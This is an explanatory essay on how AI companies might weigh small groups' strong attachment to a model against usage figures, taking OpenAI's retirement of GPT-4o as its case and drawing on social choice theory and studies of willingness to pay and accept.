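# Weighing intense minority preferences against usage figures in decisions about AI products

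## What usage shares show and what they leave out

Companies that make AI products regularly make single decisions for millions of people, such as which models to keep offering, which model should answer by default, and how warm or cautious its answers should be. The most readily available evidence is a count of what users do. This counts everyone equally, so someone who would barely notice a change matters as much as someone whose working day depends on it. The problem is much older than AI and arises whenever a small group would lose a lot from a decision and a large group would gain a little. It is part of social choice theory, the study of rules for turning many people's preferences into one decision. Scholars in that field disagree about whether strength of feeling should count at all, and some have designed voting and payment rules intended to take it into account without rewarding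 exaggeration.

AI companies rarely publish the usage figures behind their decisions. OpenAI published one in January 2026 to explain why it was withdrawing the model GPT-4o from ChatGPT despite objections from people strongly attached to the model.

### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and by the summer of 2025 it was the default model for most ChatGPT users. On August 7, 2025, the company launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o and seven other older models from the consumer app. The programmer Simon Willison noted in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (2025) that there was no transition period. Once an account had GPT-5, the older models were gone, and conversations begun in GPT-4o reopened in GPT-5.

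Complaints filled ChatGPT's forum on Reddit overnight. One commenter whom Willison quotes didn't need a better coding model and relied on GPT-4o for creative collaboration, roleplay and long conversations. On August 8 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied on Reddit that GPT-4o would return for Plus subscribers and that the company would "watch usage to determine how long to support it". VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users* reports that four days later everyone on a paid plan, from Plus at $20 a month to Pro at $200, could select the model without changing a setting. Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* reproduces a post in which he also conceded that it had been a mistake to remove models so suddenly when people had built their work around them.

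On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. It explained that newer models now had the warmth and the help with creative work that GPT-4o's users had asked for, along with controls for adjusting the tone. It also said that most usage had moved to GPT-5.2, and only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day. OpenAI retired the model on the announced date, but business, enterprise and education customers kept it inside customized versions of ChatGPT until April 3 (OpenAI, *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*).

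GPT-4o lasted longer in OpenAI's application programming interface (API), which software developers use to send requests from their own programs. OpenAI's *Deprecations*, a running list of shutdowns, lists February 17, 2026 as the shutdown date for the version named chatgpt-4o-latest and October 23, 2026 for the original version, dated May 13, 2024. Batista (2026) reported in *Fim de uma era*, four days after that date, that the October shutdown had taken place. A later edition of the list sets January 14, 2027 as the last day for the remaining text versions. Model retirement means withdrawing a model from public use, whether or not the developer keeps its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), so GPT-4o's retirement is still unfinished in December 2026.

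Low usage was probably not OpenAI's only reason for retiring GPT-4o. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI officials had found the model's potential for harm hard to contain and preferred to move people to safer models. Altman had also promised in October 2025 to keep the model for paying adults, and low usage alone would hardly have justified breaking that promise. The case is therefore a poor guide to how OpenAI weighs usage against other concerns, but it is useful for examining what a figure of 0.1% can establish.

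### The terms

A usage share is the fraction of users who choose an option in a given period. In OpenAI's notice, the option is GPT-4o and the period is a day.

Ordinal preferences only rank options, while cardinal preferences also include how large the differences are. A usage share contains less than a full ranking, since it records only each person's top pick from the options they had. Two subscribers might both rank GPT-4o above GPT-5.2, one because it is slightly more pleasant and the other because they have spent a year drafting a novel with it and cannot get the same prose anywhere else. Both count the same in a usage share, but they differ in preference intensity, which is how much better or worse one outcome is for a person than another.

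An aggregation rule is a procedure that turns many people's preferences into one decision. Majority vote is an aggregation rule, and so is "Retire any model that fewer than 1% of users choose." Both use head counts. The utilitarian sum is the total of everyone's gains and losses from a decision, each counted by its size. To pick the option with the highest sum, a company would need cardinal preferences, which measure how strongly each person prefers an option, on a scale that allows comparison between people. Whether anyone can build such a scale is a hard question, but the arithmetic that follows assumes that one exists.

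### How strong a minority's preference has to be

Suppose a decision affects N users. A share s of them lose by it, and their average loss is a. The others gain, and their average gain is b. The losses then add up to s × N × a and the gains to (1 − s) × N × b. The decision lowers the utilitarian sum when the losses are larger:

s × a > (1 − s) × b

Dividing both sides by s and by b gives the threshold:

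a / b > (1 − s) / s

The inequality now depends only on the minority's share of users and the two averages, not on the number of users. When the minority is 10% of users, the right-hand side is 0.9 / 0.1, so each member of the minority must lose on average more than 9 times what each of the others gains. That threshold rises to 99 times at 1% and 999 times at 0.1%, which is OpenAI's figure.

How strongly a ratio of 999 to 1 favors the majority depends on b, the gain to each of its members. If retiring a model gives each of them a benefit worth one cent, a member of the minority has to lose more than $9.99 worth for the minority's loss to outweigh the majority's gain. That is about half the price of one month of ChatGPT Plus, and someone who uses the model every day could plausibly lose that much. If each member of the majority gains a dollar's worth, the threshold rises to $999, a loss that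 far fewer people could plausibly claim.

People who preferred GPT-5.2, however strongly, could use it both before and after OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026, so the retirement itself gave them nothing new. The usage figure is likely to mislead readers into comparing these people with those who prefer GPT-4o, as though one of the two models had to go. Any gain for other users has to come from what OpenAI does with the money, staff and computing capacity it no longer uses for GPT-4o. OpenAI made this point when it said that retirement "allows us to focus on improving the models most people use today". Such improvements may reach everybody or only some people, or may be too small for anyone to notice.

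The formula takes this in easily. Let g be the fraction of the others who gain anything, let b be the average gain among those who do, and let the rest gain nothing. The threshold becomes:

a / b > g × (1 − s) / s

With s at 0.1% and g at 1%, the minority needs a ratio of about 10 to 1. With g at 0.1%, the ratio falls to just under 1, because about as many people gain as lose. If nobody else gains, any loss to the minority turns the sum against the decision. The same usage share is therefore compatible with a threshold of 999 or of zero, and knowing the share doesn't help to choose between them.

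Because a and b are averages, they can hide large differences between people. If one in ten of the people who choose GPT-4o would lose 1,000 units and the other nine would lose 1 unit each, their average loss is 100.9, and nearly all of it falls on 0.01% of users. Some people may also have a lot to gain from retirement. The Decoder reports that a California judge consolidated 13 lawsuits against OpenAI over ChatGPT users who killed themselves, attempted suicide, suffered breakdowns or, in at least one case, killed someone, and that doctors had linked GPT-4o with psychotic delusions. If retirement spares one person in 100,000 a loss of 100,000 units, that adds one unit to the average gain per person. Some of those spared may choose the model daily, in which case their benefit belongs in a and makes it smaller. The threshold formula shows only how large the differences in stakes must be before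 a head count and a utilitarian sum support different decisions, and is not an argument for minorities as such.

### What 0.1% of users amounted to

OpenAI's notice gives a percentage but no headcount, and it does not define the group of users the percentage refers to. Journalists' estimates of the headcount therefore differ. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, started from an estimated 100 million daily users and arrived at about 100,000 people. TechRadar's *I’m losing one of the most important people in my life* used an estimated 800 million weekly users and arrived at around 800,000. The Decoder reported "hundreds of thousands".

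Both ends of that range are uncertain. Quiroz-Gutierrez gives no source for the 100 million. A month after the notice, OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) put ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 900 million. If only 100 million of them used it on a typical day, eight out of nine weekly users did not use it that day, which seems high for a product of this kind but is possible. The estimate of 800,000 applies a daily rate to a weekly base. It is too high if OpenAI calculated that rate by dividing the number of people who chose GPT-4o on a day by everyone who used ChatGPT that day, but about right if OpenAI divided by weekly users.

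The headcount matters when the gain from retirement is a fixed total, such as a saving on servers and staff, rather than a small benefit to each user. The minority's losses then outweigh the gain only if their average loss exceeds the total gain divided by the number of people who lose. The last column of the table uses a hypothetical gain of $10 million to everyone else combined. The column before it uses the 50 million consumer subscribers and 9 million paying business users that OpenAI reported in February 2026.

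| User base assumed | People choosing GPT-4o each day | As a share of 59 million paying users | Average loss that would offset a $10 million gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million daily (Quiroz-Gutierrez) | 100,000 | 0.17% | $100 |
| 800 million weekly (TechRadar) | 800,000 | 1.4% | $12.50 |
| 900 million weekly (OpenAI) | 900,000 | 1.5% | $11.11 |

Counting users by the day also leaves out people who turned to GPT-4o only now and then, for one kind of writing or on a bad evening. If each user opened it on two days out of seven, the number of weekly users was three and a half times the average number of daily users. A daily figure makes no distinction between someone who asked a single question and someone who talked with the model for six hours. OpenAI must have records of how long and how often people used the model, which would give at least some indication of how much it mattered to them,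 but a share of users doesn't include that information.

### Who could choose the model

After August 2025, most ChatGPT users could not select GPT-4o. OpenAI restored it only for paid plans, and free accounts had only GPT-5, as TechRadar's *Sam Altman says the super-powerful ChatGPT-5 Pro might be coming to Plus* noted at the time. If OpenAI calculated GPT-4o's usage share from all users, most of the people it counted could not have chosen the model.

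The table's rough correction puts the share of paying users who chose GPT-4o each day between 0.17% and 1.5%, or between 0.2% and 1.8% if only consumer subscribers are counted. The true shares were probably a little higher, because the subscriber counts used to calculate them are too large. OpenAI published those counts in late February, after what it expected to be its two best months ever for new subscriptions, so it had fewer subscribers in January. The counts also include many subscribers who don't open ChatGPT on a given day. These estimates assume that the 0.1% referred to all users. If OpenAI counted only paying users, no correction is needed, and about 59,000 people chose GPT-4o each day, which is lower than any of the published estimates.

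Even the top of the range is a small minority, but it would lower the threshold from 999 to about 65 for a decision that affected only paying users.

The higher share does not show that 1% or 2% of free users also wanted GPT-4o. People who loved the model had a reason to subscribe or stay subscribed, so they are probably overrepresented among paying users. Free users lost nothing in February 2026 because they had already lost GPT-4o six months earlier. An assessment of what users lost in the final retirement should therefore count the people who still used the model, and their share of all users is irrelevant. Free users matter a great deal to the wider question of whether ChatGPT should offer such a model at all, but no published usage figure covers them.

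The procedure is also somewhat circular. In August 2025 OpenAI decided who could select GPT-4o, made a different model the default, and announced that it would watch usage to decide how long to keep the old one. In January 2026 it cited low usage. Some of the decline surely came from people trying the newer models and liking them. But the company's own restrictions would have produced a low share among all users even if tastes hadn't changed, so the low share is weak evidence that the restrictions did little harm.

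### Who changed the default

Many people use whatever comes up first. The best evidence of this on ChatGPT comes from the same week in August 2025, when GPT-5 began choosing automatically, from the content of the prompt, which underlying model should respond. Before then, anyone who wanted a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers, had to find it in a menu of names such as o3 and o4-mini, and many users never left GPT-4o. Three days after the launch, Altman reported that the share of free users who used a reasoning model on a given day had risen from under 1% to 7%, and the share of Plus subscribers from 7% to 24% (recorded in Willison, 2025).

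Few people's preferences among models change that much in three days. The menu was not the only thing that changed, since people were curious about the new release, OpenAI was doubling usage limits for Plus subscribers that week (Willison, 2025), and some free users may have gained access. Still, use more than tripled among people who had paid for the menu and could have used it all along, which suggests that the old 7% was a poor measure of how many would use a reasoning model if they did not have to look for it. The new 24% is no better as a measure of preference, because it depends on how OpenAI tuned its automatic choice, and people whom the software sends to a reasoning model have not expressed a preference for one.

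Until August 2025 this inertia inflated GPT-4o's usage share, which included everyone who had never opened the menu and so overstated how many people preferred it. After that, the inertia raised GPT-5's share instead. Supporters of GPT-4o made this objection in a February 2026 petition, arguing that ChatGPT had for months been moving people to GPT-5 automatically, so that anyone who wanted GPT-4o had to switch back by hand, according to the Chinese technology outlet 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026). The same article reports that from late September 2025 users noticed a different model sometimes answering when a conversation turned emotional or sensitive, although they had selected GPT-4o. OpenAI explained this as a safety measure. It also made GPT-4o less attractive to select for the conversations that many of its admirers valued most.

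One fair reply to the objection about defaults is that paying users could switch back to GPT-4o in a few clicks. Anyone who would not do that cannot have cared about it very much, unless they did not know it was still available. On this view, the default mostly removed people with mild preferences from the count, and they lost almost nothing when the model was retired. The reply is largely right about February 2026, but it also makes the 0.1% harder to dismiss, because the people who remained had stronger preferences than the average person who liked GPT-4o. The same friction that lowers s raises a. An analyst who takes the low share from the usage data but assumes an ordinary level of attachment among those users will underestimate the total loss and favor retirement too much.

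The reply is much weaker when applied to the August 2025 removal. GPT-4o was the default then, and millions of people who mildly preferred it all lost something at once, though perhaps only a little each.

### Three meanings of a low share

A low usage share can mean that few people care about an option, that few had access to it, or that few changed a default. If few people care, a company can remove the option with little harm. If few had access, the company has to recalculate the share among those who did, and the preferences of everyone else remain unknown. If few changed a default, the people counted are probably those who want the option most, and a larger number may want it less strongly.

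All three affected GPT-4o's usage share, and the published figures are not enough to separate their effects. Access is the easiest to check, because a company knows which accounts can select a given model and could report the model's share among those accounts. Measuring the effect of defaults requires an experiment. Suppose that in the autumn of 2025 OpenAI had randomly divided its paying users into two groups, with GPT-5 as the default for the first and GPT-4o for the second, and that 2% of the first group had switched to GPT-4o and 30% of the second had switched to GPT-5. Then about 2% of users wanted GPT-4o enough to switch to it, about 30% wanted GPT-5 enough to switch to it, and the other 68% would have stayed with either default. GPT-4o's usage share would have been 2% in the first group and 70% in the second, even though random assignment makes the two groups' preferences about the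 same.

These numbers are invented, but software companies often run tests of this kind. OpenAI could have learned from this one how many people actively preferred each option, but not how strongly. Clicking away from a default shows that the difference is worth at least a few seconds to someone, but a person who would pay a few hundred dollars for it makes the same click.

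## Measuring how strongly people care and comparing it between people

To tell a mild preference from a strong one, a company has to ask people how much they care, or find out what they would do, pay or give up for the option they prefer. Economists and psychologists have tried many ways of doing this, all of which rest on assumptions about how people answer or behave. Even a good measure of how strongly one person cares may be on a different scale from a good measure for someone else.

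### Asking people

Ratings are the easiest measure to collect. A user gives one model 9 out of 10 and another 6, and the analyst treats the 3-point difference as preference intensity. That is correct only if a step from 6 to 7 is as large an improvement as one from 8 to 9, and if the steps mean the same to every user. Neither is likely. Some people give a 10 to anything that works, others never go above 8, and anyone who has already given a 10 cannot show that another model is far better. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) collected willingness-to-pay answers for use in AI training, and note in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that a 1 on a five-point scale is not meaningfully a fifth as good as a 5. Users can also exaggerate their ratings without giving anything up.

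Money has evenly spaced steps, since $5 is five times $1 whoever pays it. Willingness to pay is the most a person would pay for something. The simplest way to measure it is to ask people in a survey, for example how much extra they would pay each month on top of their subscription for access to an older model. The analyst then has to assume that people would pay what they say, and that the amount reflects how much they want the model and not how much money they have.

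Hypothetical bias is the difference between what people say in a survey and what they do when the money is real, and it usually makes stated amounts too high. Kanya (2019) pooled studies that compared stated with actual payments and found an overall effect size of 1.79. Read as a ratio, this means people said they would pay almost 80% more than they did. The studies varied a great deal, so dividing every survey answer by 1.79 would not correct the bias. John List and Craig Gallet found in an earlier meta-analysis (2001) that the bias was smaller for willingness to pay than for willingness to accept, which is the least a person would take to give something up.

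### Paying people to give something up

Researchers can avoid hypothetical bias by carrying out the choices people make. In the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure, which Gordon Becker, Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak published in 1964, a participant names a price and chance determines the offer. Suppose Dana would need at least $30 to go without an older model for a month. A researcher asks her for the smallest payment she would accept, then draws a whole-dollar offer between $1 and $100, each equally likely. If the offer is at least as high as Dana's figure, she receives the full offer and loses the model for a month. If it is lower, she keeps the model and is paid nothing.

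Dana's figure determines whether she accepts the offer, but not how much she receives, so she does best by naming her true minimum. If she says $50 and the offer turns out to be $45, she keeps a model worth $30 to her and misses a gain of $15. If she says $10 and the offer is $12, she gives up the model for $18 less than it is worth to her. Averaged over all 100 possible offers, saying $50 costs her $1.90 and saying $10 costs her $2.10. Saying $35 costs her only 10 cents on average, so she has little incentive to get her figure right to within a few dollars.

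People also have to understand the procedure, and many don't. Timothy Cason and Charles Plott (2014) gave participants a card that the experimenters would buy back for $2 and used the procedure to ask for their lowest selling price. Fewer than one in five named $2 at the first attempt. People's answers also shift with the distribution of the random prices, a difficulty that *On the Reliability of the BDM Mechanism* discusses. Dana might say $30 when offers run up to $100 and $45 when they run up to $300, although the model is worth the same to her.

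Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers (2019), in *Using massive online choice experiments to measure changes in well-being*, mostly relied on a simpler question. They asked a representative sample of US Facebook users to choose between keeping Facebook and giving it up for a month for a stated payment. Each person saw one amount between $1 and $1,000. The researchers told everyone that they would carry out the choice of one respondent in 200, paying at the end of the month after verifying that the person had stayed off Facebook. The share of people who keep Facebook falls as the offer rises, and the offer at which half would keep it is the median willingness to accept.

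The median was $48.49 in the summer of 2016 and $37.76 a year later. The 95% confidence intervals were $32.04 to $72.24 and $27.19 to $51.97, so the apparent fall could be chance. People who spent more time on Facebook or had more friends there valued it more, as expected if the answers measured something real. The researchers also tried the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure on Facebook, and the results did not differ significantly. Because the stakes were real, it was best to answer honestly, but only by a small margin. Someone who needed $40 to give up Facebook but turned down $50 had a 1 in 200 chance of losing $10, an average loss of 5 cents.

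In a European laboratory, the same team measured how much students would need to be paid to give up other services for a month. The medians were €536 for WhatsApp, €97 for Facebook, €59 for digital maps, €6.79 for Instagram and zero for Twitter. Students said in interviews that they used WhatsApp to coordinate with family, friends and classmates. Most of its value probably came from the people they could reach on it. A student who left alone would lose that value, but might keep it if everyone moved to another app together.

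The team's largest surveys were hypothetical and asked about giving up whole categories of services for a year. In 2017 the median was $17,530 for search engines, $8,414 for email, $3,648 for maps and $322 for social media. The social media figure is hard to reconcile with the Facebook experiment, since twelve months at $37.76 would come to $453 for Facebook alone. The surveys covered internet users in general and the experiment only Facebook users, but the comparison still suggests that the absolute figures are rough. The values also do not rise in proportion to time. Giving up Facebook for two weeks was worth 2.7 times as much as giving it up for one, and a month was worth 4.5 times as much. A price for one month is therefore a poor guide to what people lose when a service disappears for good.

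A few extreme answers barely change a median, so it can't show whether a minority cares intensely. Twitter's median of zero shows that at least half of those students would have given it up for nothing. If one student in twenty had needed €5,000 to give it up, the median would still have been zero. A mean would include that student's answer, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn that a small fraction of people with extreme valuations can have undue influence on anything calculated from the whole curve. An analyst needs those extreme valuations to tell whether a few people care enormously, but they are the hardest to measure.

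### What people would need to give up AI chatbots

Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues applied the same type of question to AI in *What is Generative AI Worth?* (2026). In March 2026 they asked a sample of US adults who used AI whether they would give up all AI tools, such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude or Copilot, for one month in exchange for an amount between $1 and $500. They had 1,908 answers after cleaning the data. The median was about $11.40 and the mean was $124.50. In July 2025 the mean had been $98, and the paper gives two figures for the median, $3.39 and $2.27.

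The mean is eleven times the median because a minority would need far more than everyone else. Of the respondents who were offered $500, 12% refused it. The researchers capped valuations at $500, so these people contribute roughly $60 of the $124.50 mean, or almost half. If their true average were $1,500, the overall mean would rise by $120 and nearly double, while the median would not change. In *What is generative AI worth?*, which tracks the estimates over time, Nguyen also infers from the gap in a July 2026 survey that a small number of users get outsized value. By then the estimated total for the United States had risen to $183 billion a year, from $172 billion in March, although the value per user had fallen slightly.

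The choices were hypothetical, so respondents lost nothing by refusing $500. Some of the 12% would surely have accepted a real offer. Others may have needed AI to do their jobs and would have refused even $5,000. The survey cannot show how many belonged to each group.

A question about all AI tools also measures a much larger loss than the retirement of one model. When GPT-4o disappeared from ChatGPT, its users could still use GPT-5.2, Claude or Gemini. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no significant difference in valuation between users of different chatbots, and people who used several did not value AI significantly more or less. They suggest that the tools may therefore be close substitutes for the average user. If so, the average user loses little when one model is retired, but someone who finds every substitute useless could lose nearly as much as if all the tools disappeared. A figure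 for the average user cannot rule out that such people exist.

An AI company could measure how strongly users care about a model better than outside researchers can. It could offer randomly chosen users of an older model a payment to have only that model switched off in their accounts for a month, and it would not need to check whether they had stopped using it. But the company would have to run the experiment before announcing a retirement, because people who think their answers could save a model have a reason to name a high price.

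### Why people ask for more than they would pay

Willingness to accept usually exceeds willingness to pay. *How Much Would You Pay to Use Facebook?* (Sunstein, 2018) reports a pilot survey in which the median user would pay $1 to use Facebook for a month but would need $59 to stop using it for a month. *Valuing Facebook* (2019) reports a similarly large gap in a national survey that included Twitter, YouTube and Instagram. The gap is usually smaller than in these surveys. The World Happiness Report (2026) puts willingness to accept at about twice willingness to pay in many experiments, and *A new meta-analysis on the WTP/WTA disparity* (Tunçel and Hammitt, 2014) reports an average ratio of 3.28 across the studies it covers.

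Limited income explains part of the gap, because people can't pay more than they have but can accept any amount. Usually this part is tiny. Suppose that a person's satisfaction from money grows with the logarithm of monthly income y, so that a 1% raise is worth the same to rich and poor, and that access to a model adds a fixed amount k. The most the person would pay, p, leaves them as well off with the model and less money as they would be without it:

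ln(y − p) + k = ln(y), so p = y(1 − e^(−k))

The least they would accept, w, leaves them as well off without the model and with more money:

ln(y + w) = ln(y) + k, so w = y(e^k − 1)

The ratio of w to p is e^k. With an income of $3,000 and k at 0.01, the person would pay $29.85 and accept $30.15, a ratio of 1.01. The ratio reaches 2 only if k is about 0.69, which means the person would spend half their income on the model. Few people value a chatbot that much, so income alone cannot produce the gaps that surveys find.

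Economists have proposed several other causes. W. Michael Hanemann showed in 1991 that the gap can be large even for people who behave exactly as standard theory assumes, if the good has no close substitute. Money can't fully replace such a good, but people's incomes still limit what they would pay for it. Other researchers emphasize the endowment effect, the tendency to value something more because you already have it. Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler (1990) gave coffee mugs to some students. The median owner wanted $7.12 to sell, and the median buyer would pay $2.87. Other students without mugs could choose between receiving a mug and receiving money, and the median student preferred the mug to amounts up to $3.12. These students faced the same two outcomes as the owners, a mug or cash, so neither income nor a lack of substitutes can explain why the owners wanted more than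 twice as much.

Sunstein suggests that a willingness to pay of $1 may be a token amount, named in protest by people who resent being charged for Facebook after always using it for free. Cason and Plott argued that misunderstanding the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure can also look like an endowment effect, but *Game Form Misconceptions Are Not Necessary...* reports an experiment that identified which participants understood the incentives and found that the gap between willingness to pay and willingness to accept can occur without misunderstanding. Tunçel and Hammitt found that weak survey methods explain only part of the gap. It is smaller for ordinary private goods than for public goods, and smaller among people with experience of valuing the good in real markets.

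The choice between the two measures can determine the decision. Suppose again that GPT-4o had 800,000 daily users and that its retirement was worth $10 million to everyone else, so the break-even loss was $12.50 per user. At Sunstein's $1 per person, the users would lose $800,000 and the retirement would clearly be worthwhile. At $59, they would lose $47.2 million and it would not be. The $1 and $59 figures are medians for Facebook, a different product, but switching measures would change the estimated loss more than correcting any plausible error in the usage figures.

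When a company takes something away, willingness to accept is usually the better measure, because it starts from what people have. Measuring willingness to pay means asking people what they would pay to get back what they had the day before, which assumes the company was entitled to remove it. That assumption was especially doubtful for GPT-4o's paying adult users, because Altman had promised them the model. Willingness to pay is the natural measure for people offered a new model they have never used.

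Using one measure for losses and the other for gains has a drawback, however. Suppose half of a model's users would pay $10 a month to keep it and would need $30 to give it up, while the other half would pay $20 for its replacement. The replacement wins by $20 to $10 if we compare what each group would pay, but loses by $30 to $20 if we compare the compensation the first group would need with what the second group would pay. Companies that always used the second comparison would keep many products that nearly everyone would be glad to have left behind a year later. Part of the $30 is probably a real loss, and part is a reluctance that fades once people get used to the replacement. Asking people again after several months without the old model would help separate the two.

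### What people do

Companies can also look for strong preferences in behavior they already record, such as cancellations. Cancellations involve real money, but they show only that a subscription is now worth less to someone than its price. Suppose two people each pay $20 a month, and a model's retirement reduces the monthly value of the subscription from $200 to $50 for one and from $21 to $19 for the other. The first loses $150 in value a month and keeps paying, while the second loses $2 and cancels. The people who cancel are those who were already close to leaving, and they are not necessarily the people who lost most.

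Most users also have no paid subscription to cancel. New England Public Media (2026) cites Bank of America Institute transaction data showing that only about 3% of US households were paying for AI in February 2026. Some subscribers forget they have a subscription, and others have an employer who pays for it.

Data on hours of use are available for everyone, including free users, and give some evidence of how much people care. In the 2026 survey, frequency of use was the strongest predictor of how much money people would need to give up AI. The median was $36.90 higher for regular users than for infrequent users, while access to a paid subscription added only $2.90. But using hours to measure intensity assumes that an hour is worth about the same to every user and for every purpose. A programmer may need only ten minutes to fix a fault that would otherwise have taken up a day, while someone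 who can't sleep may talk to a chatbot for four hours.

People also spend time in ways they regret. *Valuing Facebook* suggests that social media may be "Wasting Time Goods", which people spend time on but would not, on reflection, pay for. Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song estimated in *Digital Addiction* (2022) that self-control problems caused 31% of social media use. If chatbots can have a similar effect, a company that uses hours to measure how strongly people care will give the most weight to the users a model may be harming.

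Response times can also indicate strength of preference, more subtly, because people usually choose faster when they prefer one option by a wide margin. Arkady Konovalov and Ian Krajbich (2019), in *Revealed Strength of Preference*, showed that even when everyone in an experiment chose the same option, the time each person took could help to rank them by strength of preference and predict their choices on other problems. The method requires that nothing else explains the differences in speed. Users may choose slowly between two chatbot answers only because both are long, or quickly because they did not read them. There is also a limit to how fast anyone can click, so a choice may take about a second whether the preference is worth $10 or $1,000.

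The last measure is tolerance of inconvenience. Albert Nichols and Richard Zeckhauser argued in *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients* (1982) that a government could direct aid to people who need it by making the aid tedious to obtain. Economists call such a requirement an ordeal. If standing in line for two hours is about equally burdensome for everyone, only people who value the aid at more than two hours of their time will do it, and the government doesn't need to check their claims. An AI company could apply the idea by asking users to spend 30 minutes each month renewing access to an older model. Users who did so would show that the model was worth at least that much of their time. The company could also estimate how many would accept a longer task by randomly varying the time required of each user.

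Unlike prices, ordeals do not favor people with money, but some people find it harder than others to spare the time and effort. Someone with a disability, two jobs or little confidence with computers may need a model badly and still fail to finish the process. The evidence from public programs is mixed. In an Indonesian experiment, Vivi Alatas and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Targeting*, found that recipients of cash aid were much poorer when people had to apply than when they were enrolled automatically under the same asset test, but that making the application harder did not improve the selection further. Manasi Deshpande and Yue Li (2019), in *Who Is Screened Out?*, found that closures of US Social Security offices, which made it harder to apply for disability benefits, reduced the number of recipients nearby by 16%. The people who dropped out were disproportionately those with little education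 and moderately severe conditions.

An ordeal also wastes the time and effort it uses to measure how much people care. If 100,000 users each spend half an hour on a form, they lose 50,000 hours that nobody else gains, whereas a subscriber who pays $10 for an old model gives the company $10 more to spend on running it. Public protest takes effort too, although organizers can make it easy for each participant.

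### Whether comparison between people is possible

Even an analyst who had solved all of these problems and knew exactly how Dana feels about every model would need a common unit to add her loss to someone else's gain. The British economist Lionel Robbins argued in *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* (1932) that science cannot supply one. Observers can establish which of two things Dana prefers, and which her neighbor prefers, but not that Dana's satisfaction is greater than her neighbor's. In 1938 he illustrated the point with a story about a Brahmin who rejected utilitarianism because he considered himself ten times as capable of happiness as an untouchable. Robbins had no sympathy for him, but concluded that science could not have settled their disagreement.

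Kenneth Arrow, who founded modern social choice theory, took the view in *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951) that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning". The mathematical reason is that a person's choices don't determine which scale to use for her preferences. Economists can put one person's preferences on a cardinal scale without using money by asking about gambles. If Dana finds getting model B for certain exactly as good as a gamble with a 60% chance of model A and a 40% chance of model C, then setting A at 1 and C at 0 puts B at 0.6. But values of 1,000 for A, 600 for B and 0 for C describe the same preferences and imply the same choices. In a sum across people, these larger numbers would make her preferences count a thousand times as much.

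Arrow therefore worked only with rankings, and proved that no rule for combining rankings of three or more options can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions. Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that adding cardinal information, meaning numbers for how strongly each person prefers each option, doesn't remove the difficulty if those numbers can't be compared between people. A utilitarian sum requires that comparison, and measuring each person's preferences more finely doesn't provide it.

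John Harsanyi, an economist who defended utilitarianism, replied in 1955 that people compare satisfactions all the time, for example when they decide which of two friends would get more from a spare ticket. They imagine themselves in another person's position, with that person's tastes and history. Harsanyi regarded these comparisons as factual judgments that can be wrong and that evidence can improve, because biology and experience cause the differences in how people feel. If two people behave alike in every relevant way, he thought it unjustified to suppose, as the Brahmin did, that one of them feels ten times as much.

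Harsanyi's reply is persuasive against the claim that comparisons between people are meaningless, but it does not show that they can be precise. Two careful people may imagine the same stranger's loss and reach different conclusions, and the assumption of hidden similarity helps less when people behave very differently. But precision is not always necessary. For a minority of 10%, the threshold is a ratio of only 9 to 1. If an analyst estimates the ratio at 200 and might be wrong by a factor of ten either way, the true ratio is at least 20, which is still above the threshold. For a minority of 0.1%, the threshold is 999, and the same estimate is inconclusive because the true ratio could be anywhere from 20 to 2,000.

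### Putting everyone on one scale

The usual practical answer is to put everybody's preferences on the same scale, which economists call normalization, and then add them up. Different normalization rules can lead to different decisions from the same preferences. Suppose a company has three users and can offer only one of three models. The table shows how much each user would pay per month to have each model instead of the one they like least.

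| User | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | $190 | $0 | $200 |
| Jonas | $0 | $20 | $10 |
| Mei | $10 | $9 | $0 |

If we add up the dollar amounts without adjusting them, C wins with $210, mostly because Ines would pay far more than the others for anything she likes. She may care twenty times as much, or she may have a lot of money. In the formula for willingness to pay, a person with ten times the income pays ten times as much for the same benefit k. If Ines earns twenty times what Jonas and Mei each earn, dividing her amounts by 20 reduces them to $9.50, $0 and $10. B then wins with $29, against $20 for C and $19.50 for A. AI companies seldom know their users' incomes, so they would have trouble making that correction.

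Amrita Dhillon and Jean-François Mertens defended equal ranges in *Relative Utilitarianism* (1999). They set each person's worst option at 0 and best at 1, place the others in between and add up the results. They also showed that this is the only rule that satisfies weakened versions of Arrow's conditions, provided that preferences cover gambles as well as certain outcomes. In the example, where dollar amounts stand in for answers about gambles, Ines's values become 0.95, 0 and 1, Jonas's become 0, 1 and 0.5, and Mei's become 1, 0.9 and 0, which gives A the highest total.

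To equalize variance, an analyst subtracts each person's average from their values and divides the results by their standard deviation, a measure of how widely the values are spread. Whitfill and Slocum propose a version of this for AI feedback that divides each person's dollar amounts by that person's standard deviation. Jonas has one model exactly halfway between his best and worst, while Ines and Mei each like two models almost equally, so his standard deviation is smaller relative to his range. Dividing by it gives him more weight, and his favorite, B, wins.

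With equal credit budgets, each person receives 100 credits to divide among the models. Voice credits, a currency that people can spend only on votes, work this way. If everyone divides their credits in proportion to the dollar values in the table, Jonas gives 67 to B and 33 to C. Ines and Mei each split theirs almost evenly between two models they like, and B wins again.

| Scale | Model A | Model B | Model C | Winner |
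|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | $200 | $29 | $210 | C |
| Equal ranges | 1.95 | 1.90 | 1.50 | A |
| Equal variance | 0.24 | 0.40 | −0.65 | B |
| Equal credit budgets | 101 | 114 | 85 | B |

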